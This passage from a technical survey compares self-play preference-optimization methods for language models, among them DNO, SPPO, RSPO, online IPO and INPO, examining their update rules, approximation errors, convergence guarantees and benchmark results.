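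The abstract reports that the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%, "even after controlling for response length". The 33% is a length-controlled win rate from the larger run, but the 7% is the starting model's raw win rate. The starting model's length-controlled win rate was 10.8%, so the length-controlled gain is about 22 points instead of 26.

| Training after the first epoch of Orca-2.5 | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
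|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 7.0 | 1,174 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers, 4 epochs | 11.6 | 8.0 | 1,420 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset, 4 epochs | 19.5 | 18.2 | 1,884 |
| SPIN, 3 rounds | 16.2 | 16.1 | 1,922 |
| DNO, only pairs that GPT-4 Turbo's answer won, 3 rounds | 21.6 | 19.2 | 1,795 |
| DNO, all three rounds' pairs shuffled, 1 epoch | 18.6 | 18.3 | 1,907 |
| DNO, 3 rounds | 22.6 | 25.0 | 2,228 |
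| DNO, 10 times the prompts, 6 rounds | 33.1 | 34.4 | 2,683 |

Some of the improvement did not require preference comparisons. Two more epochs of Orca-2.5's original fine-tuning raised its LC win rate to 15.9%, and the larger DNO run scored 17 points higher than that.

That run did not improve steadily. The LC win rate fell to 9.0% after the first round, while the answers more than doubled in length, and the biggest gain, from 22.9% to 32.1%, came in the fifth round. Each round cost about $6,000 for sampling and $34,000 for GPT-4's annotations, for a total of roughly $240,000 over six rounds, not including training.

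Scores on other benchmarks changed much less. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10, the larger run rose from 6.88 to 7.42 in its second round but ended at 6.97. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions. But GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher and annotator in training and both the judge and the opponent on AlpacaEval, so part of the gain there may reflect a growing resemblance to GPT-4 Turbo. Over the three rounds on UltraFeedback, average accuracy on six multiple-choice and reasoning tests rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, although accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

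### The ablations

The simplest test of the margin filter used ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's existing comparisons. Training on only the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least one point out of ten gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000 pairs. This improvement is a practical reason to filter, whether or not the rescaling argument holds.

Several runs varied how winners were chosen. SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, has no annotator and always treats the teacher's answer as the winner. Rosset and colleagues' implementation of it scored 6 LC points below DNO. A restricted version of DNO kept the annotator but trained only on pairs that the teacher's answer had won. By the last round of full DNO, the model's response had beaten the teacher's in 64% of the new pairs, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that learning from these wins is imperative. The raw win rates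 support this conclusion, at 25.0% for full DNO and 19.2% for the restricted version. However, the LC win rates differ by only one point, which is within the sampling error for 805 instructions, so most of the apparent benefit may come from longer answers.

The best evidence for training in rounds comes from a run that trained the original model for one epoch on all the pairs from three rounds of DNO, shuffled together. Its LC win rate was 4 points lower than DNO's, despite using the same pairs. Updating the policy and its reference between rounds therefore seems to help, although the shuffled run had the highest MT-Bench score in the study, 7.70.

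Rosset and colleagues could not control response length, which grew as a side effect of training. The first round raised the average response length on the training prompts from 162 words to 671, and the second reduced it to 361. The annotator's rubric reserves its top score for concise answers, but that alone did not prevent the growth.

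## SPPO (May 2024)

A month after DNO, Yue Wu, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, mostly at UCLA and Carnegie Mellon University, posted *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Like DNO, their algorithm, SPPO, trains each new policy to match the Hedge update on a fixed batch of the current policy's responses. SPPO fits each response separately, whereas DNO fits the difference between two responses. It also uses a small open preference model as its annotator instead of GPT-4.

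### Fitting one response at a time

Taking logarithms of the Hedge update gives an equation for every response y:

log( πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y) ) = η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ

SPPO treats this as a regression problem. The current policy πₜ generates K responses to each prompt, and a response's average win probability against all K (itself included) estimates its win rate. Training then minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

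That leaves log Zₜ, which DNO cancels by subtracting one response's equation from another's, as does REBEL, a similar method from the same spring. Zₜ is the average of exp( η · P(y ≻ πₜ) ) over the policy's own responses. Estimating it takes extra responses, each of which the annotator must compare with the original K. Wu and colleagues replace log Zₜ with the constant η/2, which gives the loss they use in practice:

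L(π) = average over y from πₜ of ( log( π(y) / πₜ(y) ) − η · ( P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2 ) )²

A response's probability should increase if it wins more than half the time, decrease if it wins less than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

### The error from using η/2

Averaging the Hedge equation over πₜ's own responses shows how far off the constant is. The average win rate is exactly 1/2, because the policy is playing itself, and the average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence. With hₜ₊₁ again standing for the exact Hedge update,

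log Zₜ = η/2 + KL( πₜ ‖ hₜ₊₁ )

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives this identity for a broader family of methods. The identity implies that η/2 is too small unless the Hedge update would leave the policy unchanged. However, η/2 is a good approximation when the step size is small or all win rates are close to one half.

Wu and colleagues work out two extreme cases, each with a very large number of responses. If a coin flip decides which response of each pair always wins, every win rate approaches 1/2 and log Zₜ approaches η/2. In that case there is nothing to learn. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

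log Zₜ = log( (e^η − 1) / η )

This is 0.54 for η = 1, close to the approximation of 0.5. For η = 1,000, the value in their experiments, it is about 993, while the approximation is 500. They chose η/2 partly because irregular human preferences had motivated the method, and they suggested that developers could also tune the constant.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) makes the formula for the ordered case exact by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher, so that the rewards are always evenly spread. The paper also shows why estimating Z by sampling can fail. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a penalty of β = 0.1 would require about 10⁴⁰ samples, because a few rare high rewards dominate the average. The problem is milder for win rates because they cannot exceed 1, but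 with a large η the best few responses still dominate the average.

Expanding the square shows what the wrong constant does to training. Let d be the shortfall, log Zₜ − η/2. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, SPPO's loss equals the exact loss plus

2d · KL( πₜ ‖ π )

The approximation therefore acts as an extra penalty for moving away from the current policy. In the A–B–C example, with equal starting probabilities and η = 10, the exact update gives A a probability of 57.6%, while the policy that minimizes SPPO's loss gives it 55.2%. With η = 1, the two are almost identical.

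At η = 1,000 the effect is much larger. In the ordered case, an exact Hedge update would lower the probability of every response with a win rate below 99.3%, because nearly all the probability moves to the best responses. SPPO's training target instead raises the probability of every response that wins more than half the time. This approximates Hedge poorly, but it is a more sensible goal when training uses only five responses per prompt.

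*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the same loss without approximating Zₜ. It starts from a reward function that separates winners from losers, with a chi-squared penalty on large rewards. The best such reward is proportional to the win rate minus 1/2, and writing it as a log-ratio between π and πₜ gives SPPO's loss. This derivation explains the 1/2 without any assumption about annotators, but the targets are still inconsistent with each other, because probabilities that met all of them would sum to more than one.

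### How pairwise losses can lower the winner

Wu and colleagues accept an approximate constant because canceling it also has a drawback. A pairwise loss such as DPO's or IPO's depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same amount.

Suppose the annotator is certain that one response beats another. Let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η, and b the loser's. The two losses, up to scale, are

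IPO: ( a − b − 1 )²

SPPO: ( a − 1/2 )² + ( b + 1/2 )²

If a = −4 and b = −5, the IPO loss is zero even though the winner has become less likely. The SPPO loss is 40.5, and it reaches zero only when the winner has become more likely and the loser less likely.

If the data covered every possible response, the pairwise losses would not have this freedom, because the probabilities must sum to one. With one pair per prompt, the lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement". It can be severe even when DPO trains on a single prompt with one-word answers. When the two answers had similar meanings, the words whose probability rose the most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred answer. The paper also notes that displacement is not always harmful.

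*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that preferred answers also lose probability on test prompts, and points to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers as an important cause. In SPPO both answers come from the same model, so they may well be similar. SPPO's loss gives the winner a target above its current probability, but training may not reach it. Wu and colleagues did not report whether the winners' probabilities rose, so their explanation for SPPO's advantage over IPO is plausible but untested.

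### A policy gradient with a very large step size

The squared loss also has a simple reading as reinforcement learning. At the start of a round, minimizing it moves the network's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y) · ( P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2 − (1/η) · log( π(y) / πₜ(y) ) )

This is the Nash-MD-PG update with πₜ as both the opponent and the reference, and with 1/η in place of τ. Wu and colleagues call SPPO "semi-online" because it draws samples once per round instead of before every gradient step. As in Nash-MD-PG, the 1/2 is there to reduce noise. The ideal value would be (1/η) · log Zₜ, but any constant will do while the samples come from the current policy. Once the policy has moved away from πₜ, the choice of constant and the extra penalty both start to matter.

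The paper's theorem applies to the exact loss, with the true Zₜ and true win rates. If training solves every regression perfectly and η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the average policy's duality gap after T rounds is O(1/√T). This is the usual Hedge guarantee. It doesn't cover the η/2 version or the last policy, which is the one the paper evaluates.

The step size in training is also far from what the theorem requires. The proof contains a bound that holds for any η. For every rival π, the average policy π̄ satisfies

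P(π̄ ≻ π) ≥ (1 − e^(−η)) / (2η) − KL(π ‖ π₁) / (ηT)

where π₁ is the starting policy. With η = 0.1, the first term is 0.476, so after enough rounds π̄ wins at least about 47.6% of the time against any rival. With η = 1,000, the first term is 0.0005, and the bound promises a win rate of only 0.05% however long training continues. A small step size needs many more rounds, though. Take a rival that always gives one answer, to which the starting model assigns a log-probability of −100 (plausible for a paragraph). With η = 0.1, guaranteeing 45% against it takes nearly 40,000 rounds. Wu and colleagues ran three.

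Although η = 1,000 gives very large targets, in practice the learning rate and the length of training determine how far the policy moves, much as in DNO. With five responses per prompt, the best one's estimated win rate is at most 0.9, so its target log-ratio can reach 400, which would make the response e⁴⁰⁰ times more probable. One epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is unlikely to come near that, so the log-ratio term hardly restrains the policy.

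### Results with a small annotator

The experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used only the prompts from UltraFeedback, about 60,000 split into three rounds. The annotator was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. It takes two responses together and returns a win probability, so its preferences can be cyclic. Training used only the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores from each set of five.

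This setup copied that of Snorkel, a company that had released a Mistral model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO. Wu and colleagues also ran their own iterative DPO and IPO. They chose the settings for each method by its PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
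| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 20.77 | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08 | 23.38 | 2,660 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 |
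| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1,899 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 31.73 | 31.74 | 1,962 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 35.15 | 35.98 | 2,021 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 38.77 | 39.85 | 2,066 |

SPPO improved in every round, while the LC win rates of DPO and IPO peaked early and then fell. (The paper's text gives IPO's best result as 25.45%, which doesn't match the 23.78% in its table.) SPPO leads the best round of the paper's own DPO baseline by 4.3 points but leads Snorkel's DPO model by only 2.1, and sampling error on 805 instructions could explain the smaller lead. The gap between the two DPO models shows how much the outcome depends on implementation.

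SPPO has a modest advantage on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges responses to 500 difficult user queries, the Mistral model's score rose from 12.6 to 23.3, compared with 20.7 for Snorkel's model. On MT-Bench, its score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and then recovered to 7.59, about level with Snorkel's 7.58. The difference is clearer in grade-school mathematics, where SPPO's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 42.7% over three rounds, while the DPO baseline dropped to 32.3% and IPO to 37.5%.

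When PairRM was the judge, however, IPO's last model beat SPPO's. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO was exploiting PairRM's preference for long answers, which fits the lengths in the table. But PairRM's preferences define the game that both methods are meant to solve, so SPPO's better benchmark scores can't come from playing that game better. SPPO probably scored higher because it exploited PairRM's faults less.

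An ablation suggests that the precise targets matter little. Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the winning and losing responses instead of all five, which lowered the highest possible target from 400 to 250. The final LC win rate was almost the same, at 28.26%. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the annotator's probabilities with a semantic calibration step and proves that the two players' win rates still sum to one, as the convergence theorem requires.

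### RSPO: adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

SPPO's loss refers only to the previous round's policy, so it doesn't keep the model close to its starting point μ. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) re-ran SPPO on Mistral for nine rounds. The LC win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third round and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while the average answer grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters. They suspect that the policy was over-optimizing PairRM, which is less reliable on text unlike the reference policy's.

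Their remedy, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization, adds one term to the SPPO loss:

L_RSPO(π) = L_SPPO(π) + λ · R(π, μ)

R can be any of several measures of distance from μ. Nash-MD's geometric mixture works only with the usual KL penalty, whereas RSPO needs no mixture and samples from the current policy as before.

Tang and colleagues tried the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ μ), which they call reverse KL. They also tried forward KL, KL(μ ‖ π), which penalizes the policy for giving low probability to responses that μ is likely to give; the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when π makes a response much more likely than μ does; and a combination of forward and reverse KL. The table shows LC win rates after three rounds.

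| Base model | SPPO | RSPO, reverse KL | RSPO, forward and reverse KL | RSPO, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53 | 34.21 | 35.44 | 29.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77 | 43.66 | 41.84 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.54 | 51.83 | – | – |

Reverse KL produced most of the improvement. Forward KL on its own shortened answers but lowered win rates, and on Llama it scored about two points below SPPO. Adding a little forward KL to reverse KL helped on Mistral, but the result was sensitive to the amount. Reducing the forward KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the LC win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%. On Mistral, reverse KL also made answers to the same prompt more varied, though people usually expect it to make them less varied. Tang and colleagues suggest that μ gives several kinds of good answer, so staying close to it preserves them.

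They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with penalty R if R curves at least as strongly as the entropy. Forward KL alone fails this condition. The proof also requires a step size no larger than the penalty strength, but SPPO's default η is 1,000 and the penalty weights in the experiments are between 0.01 and 1.

That mismatch also makes the size of the improvement hard to explain. RSPO estimates reverse KL by the average squared log-ratio between π and μ. In the first round πₜ is still μ, so adding this penalty is the same as running SPPO with η divided by 1 + λ. In later rounds the penalty pulls the policy back toward μ. But if RSPO kept η at 1,000, the pull would be weak compared with self-play targets in the hundreds unless the policy had already moved very far from μ. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each base model but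 ran SPPO with its default settings, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

The difference was smaller with judges other than GPT-4 Turbo. PairRM preferred the best Mistral RSPO model to SPPO's 57% of the time. ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training, gave the RSPO model an average score of 0.719 and SPPO's 0.716.

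## Online IPO and INPO (March to July 2024)

Online IPO and iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) penalize the policy for moving away from μ, unlike SPPO. Online IPO appeared in March 2024, two months before SPPO, and INPO followed in July. Both are designed to find the equilibrium of the regularized game, and both adapt the squared loss of offline IPO to responses from the model being trained.

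### Online IPO

Daniele Calandriello, Daniel Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced online IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. Offline IPO trains on pairs from a fixed opponent ν. The online version draws both responses from the current policy π and has a preference model compare them:

L(π) = average over pairs from π of ( log( π(y⁺) / μ(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / μ(y⁻) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

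Each gradient step treats the sampled pairs as fixed data, and the next step draws new ones.

The online gradient is zero exactly when π satisfies offline IPO's solution with itself as the opponent: π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π) / τ ). Only the equilibrium of the regularized game satisfies this equation. Against that equilibrium, better responses still win slightly more often than worse ones, which gives IPO a training signal. The original game's equilibrium would provide no such signal, because all the responses in its support win equally often against it.

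Calandriello and colleagues call the equilibrium the minimizer of the online loss. Strictly, it is the policy at which the updates stop, because the loss changes whenever the policy does. Tiapkin and colleagues later proved that training reaches this policy if the penalty is strong enough, and found that the updates may be unstable otherwise.

Apart from a constant factor, online IPO's average update is the same as that of Nash-MD-PG in pure self-play (β = 0). Expanding the square in the loss gives a squared difference of log-ratios, which does not depend on which response won and supplies the KL penalty. The annotator's choice affects only the remaining term, which rewards each response for its win rate against π. However, online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD-PG adjusts only one. Using both can make the gradient estimates less noisy, but the proof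 requires a condition on the policy and the preferences.

Online DPO generally reaches a different solution from online IPO, even when both sample from the current policy. Suppose there are only two responses, the better one wins 80% of the time, μ is uniform and τ = 0.5. Online IPO stops when the better response has probability 65%, which is the regularized equilibrium. Online DPO with μ as a fixed reference stops at 94%, because it uses the log-odds of winning (1.39) where IPO uses the margin above one half (0.3). Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the methods agree only if the annotators are evenly split. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the standard RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO.

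### IPO-MD

The same paper introduces IPO-MD, which combines online IPO with the opponent from Nash-MD. IPO-MD draws both responses from the geometric mixture π^(1−β) · μ^β, using the same token-by-token approximation as Nash-MD-PG. It becomes online IPO when β = 0 and IPO with μ as the fixed opponent when β = 1.

Nash-MD-PG samples one response from the policy and the other from the mixture, because a policy gradient requires samples from the policy being trained, while the squared loss does not. For the same τ and β, the two algorithms take different optimization paths but converge to the same policy, the best regularized reply to the mixture.

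That policy is not an equilibrium, but the mixture is. Raising the fixed-point formula to the power 1 − β and multiplying by μ^β gives

π^(1−β)(y) · μ^β(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( (1 − β) · P(y ≻ mixture) / τ )

This is the equilibrium equation for a penalty of τ / (1 − β), which is 14% larger than τ when β = 0.125. Training therefore finds the equilibrium of a game with this larger penalty, but developers release the model π, which is further from μ than that equilibrium is.

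### The summarization comparison

The experiments used the same kinds of models and the same judge, PaLM 2, as the original Nash-MD study. The policies had 770 million parameters and trained on news articles from the XSum dataset. The online baselines included SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss, and RL, a policy gradient on the reward model. Each method had three training runs, and every run was compared with every run of the other methods on 2,000 prompts. The table shows the average percentage of comparisons won by the model on the left.

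| Model | Against online IPO | Against IPO-MD | Against online DPO | Against Nash-MD-PG | Against SLiC | Against RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 50.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 79.1 |
| IPO-MD | 48.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.8 |
| Online DPO | 39.2 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 37.9 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 72.9 |
| SLiC | 39.2 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 50.0 | 72.8 |
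| RL | 20.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 50.0 |

Online IPO and IPO-MD performed too similarly to rank, since the standard deviation of their nine comparisons was 2.4 points. Both clearly beat the other methods, and Calandriello and colleagues conclude that these two methods are closer to a Nash equilibrium.

The settings make that conclusion doubtful. After tuning, both IPO methods used τ = 1, while Nash-MD-PG used τ = 0.008, so they were not solving the same game. With τ = 1, the equilibrium formula can make a response at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it is under μ, so the equilibrium policy's win rate against any opponent is at most 2.7 times μ's. In the original Nash-MD study, μ beat a similar RLHF policy only 1% of the time, which would limit the equilibrium policy to about 3% against it. But online IPO beat the RL policy 79% of the time. Either training went far past the equilibrium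 or, more likely, the code scales the log-probabilities differently from the formula, for instance by averaging them over tokens.

The large margin over RL is also partly due to how the models were selected. The team chose the RL model after 10,000 training steps, based on its performance against μ. For every other method, they chose the checkpoint, from up to 30,000 steps, that performed best against that RL model.

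Online IPO and online DPO also did much better than their offline versions. Calandriello and colleagues caution that the setting strongly favours online methods, because a model already fine-tuned on summaries generates good ones from the first step.

### INPO's update

Online IPO draws new responses for every gradient step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, instead collect one large batch per round, as DNO and SPPO do. The work came from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Tencent AI Lab. (Like the DNO paper, it uses η for the inverse of the step size. Here η remains the step size.)

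The simplest form of self-play would replace the current policy πₜ with the best regularized reply to it. That reply can differ greatly from πₜ, and always switching to it can leave regret growing in proportion to the number of rounds. INPO takes a limited step by online mirror descent, choosing the policy π that maximizes

average over y from π of [ P(y ≻ πₜ) − τ · log( πₜ(y) / μ(y) ) ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

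The bracket contains the response's win rate against the current policy, minus a charge if πₜ already makes that response more likely than μ does. The last term limits the size of the step. The exact solution is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ πₜ) )

INPO's update starts from the same geometric mixture as Nash-MD's but uses πₜ as the opponent. In the earlier one-step example, it gives 48.8% A, 23.5% B and 27.6% C, each within about one percentage point of Nash-MD's result.

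The practical difference is bigger, because INPO samples responses from πₜ rather than from the mixture. It needs only the mixture's log-probability for a given response, which is easy to compute up to a constant.

### One comparison instead of two win rates

As in DNO, subtracting the equations for two responses removes the normalizing constant. Define

h(π, y, y′) = log( π(y) / π(y′) ) − (1 − ητ) · log( πₜ(y) / πₜ(y′) ) − ητ · log( μ(y) / μ(y′) )

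For the exact update, this equals the scaled difference in win rates for every pair:

h(πₜ₊₁, y, y′) = η · ( P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ) )

One could fit this equation by least squares, but that requires the win rates. DNO-Prct avoids them by setting every target to 1, and SPPO estimates them from a handful of responses. INPO draws two responses independently from πₜ, asks the annotator which is better, and uses the loss

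L(π) = average of ( h(π, y⁺, y⁻) − η/2 )²

For a single pair, this target can have the wrong sign. In the A–B–C example with equal starting probabilities, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than C's, so the correct value of h for A and C is +0.1η. But C beats A 60% of the time, so the average target for that pair is −0.1η. The comparisons with B correct this. The average target is 0.3η for A over B and 0.2η for B over C, and the least-squares fit to all the pairs gives the correct value of +0.1η for A over C.

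This works in general because h is a difference of two terms, a(y) − a(y′), each of which depends on only one response. Expanding the square leaves two parts that depend on π. One is h², which is the same whether the target comes from a comparison or from win rates. The other is the product of h and its target. With single comparisons, the average of that product is

η · average of ( a(y) − a(y′) ) · ( P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ) = 2η · average of a(y) · ( P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2 )

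Since a(y) does not depend on y′, averaging over y′ turns the probability of beating one response into the win rate against πₜ. With the true win rates as targets, the average is

η · average of ( a(y) − a(y′) ) · ( P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ) )

and it reduces to the same expression, because πₜ's average win rate against itself is 1/2. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same minimizer. If η = 1/τ, πₜ drops out of h and the loss is the same as online IPO's, with new samples once per round.

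INPO's loss requires less annotation than a loss that uses estimated win rates, because it needs only one comparison per training pair. Estimating win rates by comparing eight responses with each other takes 28 comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the number of responses. However, each comparison is a noisy signal, and the two losses are equivalent only with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues leave the analysis of finite samples to future work.

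### What INPO guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove two convergence results for exact updates. Both assume that |log( π(y) / μ(y) )| never exceeds some bound B for the policies that arise in training. With a suitable step size, the duality gap of the average policy after T rounds is at most a constant times C · √(D / T), where C is the larger of Bτ and 1, and D is the largest KL divergence from μ of any policy under consideration.

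The result for the last policy starts from a one-step bound like Nash-MD's:

KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ πₜ) + 8η²C²

With the same shrinking step size as in Nash-MD, this leads to

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32C² / ( τ² · (T + 1) )

When C = 1, the bound is four times Nash-MD's. The bound depends on B because INPO's gradient contains the log-ratio between πₜ and μ, which could be large, while Nash-MD's second part uses only win rates. The assumption holds for exact updates starting from μ, because each update multiplies the range of log(πₜ / μ) by 1 − ητ and adds at most η, so the range never exceeds 1/τ. B can therefore be set to 1/τ, which gives C = 1.

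The experiments used a constant step size of 200 and τ = 1/600. Even with the theorem's shrinking step size, the bound for that τ is about 2.9 million after three rounds, although the equilibrium is at most 300 from μ. So the theorem does not explain why three rounds of training help.

Sampling adds a further difficulty because INPO trains only on responses that its current policy generates. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, by Tianlong Nan and colleagues, constructs a game in which INPO needs on the order of e^(1/(4τ)) samples to make real progress. This worst case shows that self-play does not guarantee finding a good response that μ rarely gives.

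### Training from Llama-3-8B

The main experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and ran for three rounds, with a new set of prompts in each. Zhang and colleagues tried two annotators, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model.

The practical algorithm samples eight responses to each prompt from the policy and trains on the best and the worst, rather than on two independent samples. It finds the best and worst responses with a knockout tournament of 11 preference-model comparisons: four in the first round, three among the winners, three among the losers, and one between the best and the worst. If the supposed worst wins that last comparison, the algorithm discards the pair.

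These choices break the argument for the single-comparison loss, which holds only if both responses come independently from πₜ. The last filter also removes evidence of cycles. A perfectly consistent annotator would never prefer the tournament's loser to its winner, so such a result means either noise or a cycle, and the program discards it in either case.

The table shows LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the results on two other benchmarks. "No KL" means INPO with τ = 0.

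| Model | Annotator | LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| INPO, no KL | Reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 | 8.10 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO, no KL | Preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 | 8.31 |
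| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO's best LC win rate on AlpacaEval is 42.6%, slightly above the 40.5% listed for Claude 3 Opus, a far larger model. But Claude 3 Opus scores 60.4% on Arena-Hard and INPO scores 37.8%, so the AlpacaEval result does not mean the two are comparable.

INPO scores better with the preference model than with the reward model, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption matters. But INPO leads iterative DPO by 9 points even when both use the reward model, whose preferences cannot be cyclic. Most of INPO's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the squared loss or the tuning. The team searched over five step sizes for INPO and ran the baselines from their public code. The preference model may also have helped just by being a more accurate annotator, since earlier work found that it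 does better on a benchmark for reward models.

INPO's lead was smaller when training started from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through RLHF. INPO reached an LC win rate of 41.8%, compared with 39.2% for SPPO and 35.4% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 42.5%, against 37.9% for SPPO.

Results on six academic benchmarks followed a similar pattern. Starting from the supervised model, INPO raised the average score from 55.5 to 60.0, slightly above SPPO's 59.5 and iterative DPO's 58.8. The biggest gains were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (53.4 to 64.9), and on grade-school math (73.4 to 80.8). When INPO started from the Instruct model, the average barely changed, from 57.8 to 57.9. TruthfulQA improved by 6 points, but the score for following explicit instructions fell by 5 points.

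### The KL term and the step size

Removing the KL term lowered INPO's LC win rate by 2.2 points with the reward model as annotator and by 1.0 with the preference model. INPO did better with the term on all three benchmarks with both annotators, but each figure appears to come from a single training run. When Nan and colleagues trained INPO three times at each of several settings, the LC win rates had standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.8 points, so chance could explain the drops. Three rounds may also be too few to show what the KL term is for, since SPPO without one began to deteriorate only after its third round.

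The step size had a much clearer effect in the runs by Nan and colleagues, who started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a reward model as the annotator. At a step size of about 133, INPO raised the LC win rate from 28.6% to 45.8%. Doubling the step size gave 44.2%, and quadrupling it gave 39.6%. At eight times the original step size, the model scored worse than it had before training, with its LC win rate falling to 26.8% and its Arena-Hard score falling from 36.4% to 17.7%. Their own method, which adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one and also trains a separate adversary, reached an LC win rate of 47.9% at the same step size.

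## The update rules compared

Nash-MD, SPO, DNO, SPPO and INPO each have an exact version, which assumes known win rates and perfect training. In every one of them the next policy has the form

π_next(y) ∝ anchor(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ opponent) )

The anchor is the policy that the step starts from, and the opponent is the policy whose responses y has to beat. For any two responses, the step multiplies the ratio of their anchor probabilities by exp(η × the difference in their win rates against the opponent). With η = 1, that factor is at most e, or about 2.7.

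Online IPO takes gradient steps and has no such formula, but Munos and colleagues describe it as a deep-learning version of mirror descent on the regularized game. INPO's update is also mirror descent on that game. In the table, "mixture" means the geometric mixture π_t^(1−ητ) · μ^(ητ), and the query counts assume one comparison per distinct pair.

| Algorithm | Game solved | Opponent | Anchor | Training loss | Annotator queries per prompt | Guarantee for exact updates |
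|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularized | Mixture | Mixture | Policy gradient | 1 per pair | Last policy, 1/T |
| SPO | Original | π_t | π_t | Policy gradient | k(k − 1)/2 for k responses | Average policy, 1/√T |
| DNO | Original | π_t | π_t | Cross-entropy on pairs (DPO loss in practice) | 6 answers scored side by side | Average policy, 1/√T |
| SPPO | Original | π_t | π_t | Squared error on single responses | 10 for 5 responses | Average policy, 1/√T |
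| Online IPO | Regularized | π_t | Mixture, approximately | Squared error on pairs | 1 per pair, with new pairs at every gradient step | Updates stop only at the equilibrium |
| INPO | Regularized | π_t | Mixture | Squared error on pairs | 1 per pair in theory, 11 for 8 responses in practice | Average policy, 1/√T; last policy, 1/T |

The 1/√T bounds are on the duality gap, while the 1/T bounds are on the KL divergence from the equilibrium. A KL divergence of order 1/T still lets win rates differ from the equilibrium's by an amount of order 1/√T, so the last-policy results are not really faster. Their advantage is that they apply to the last policy, which is the one developers release.

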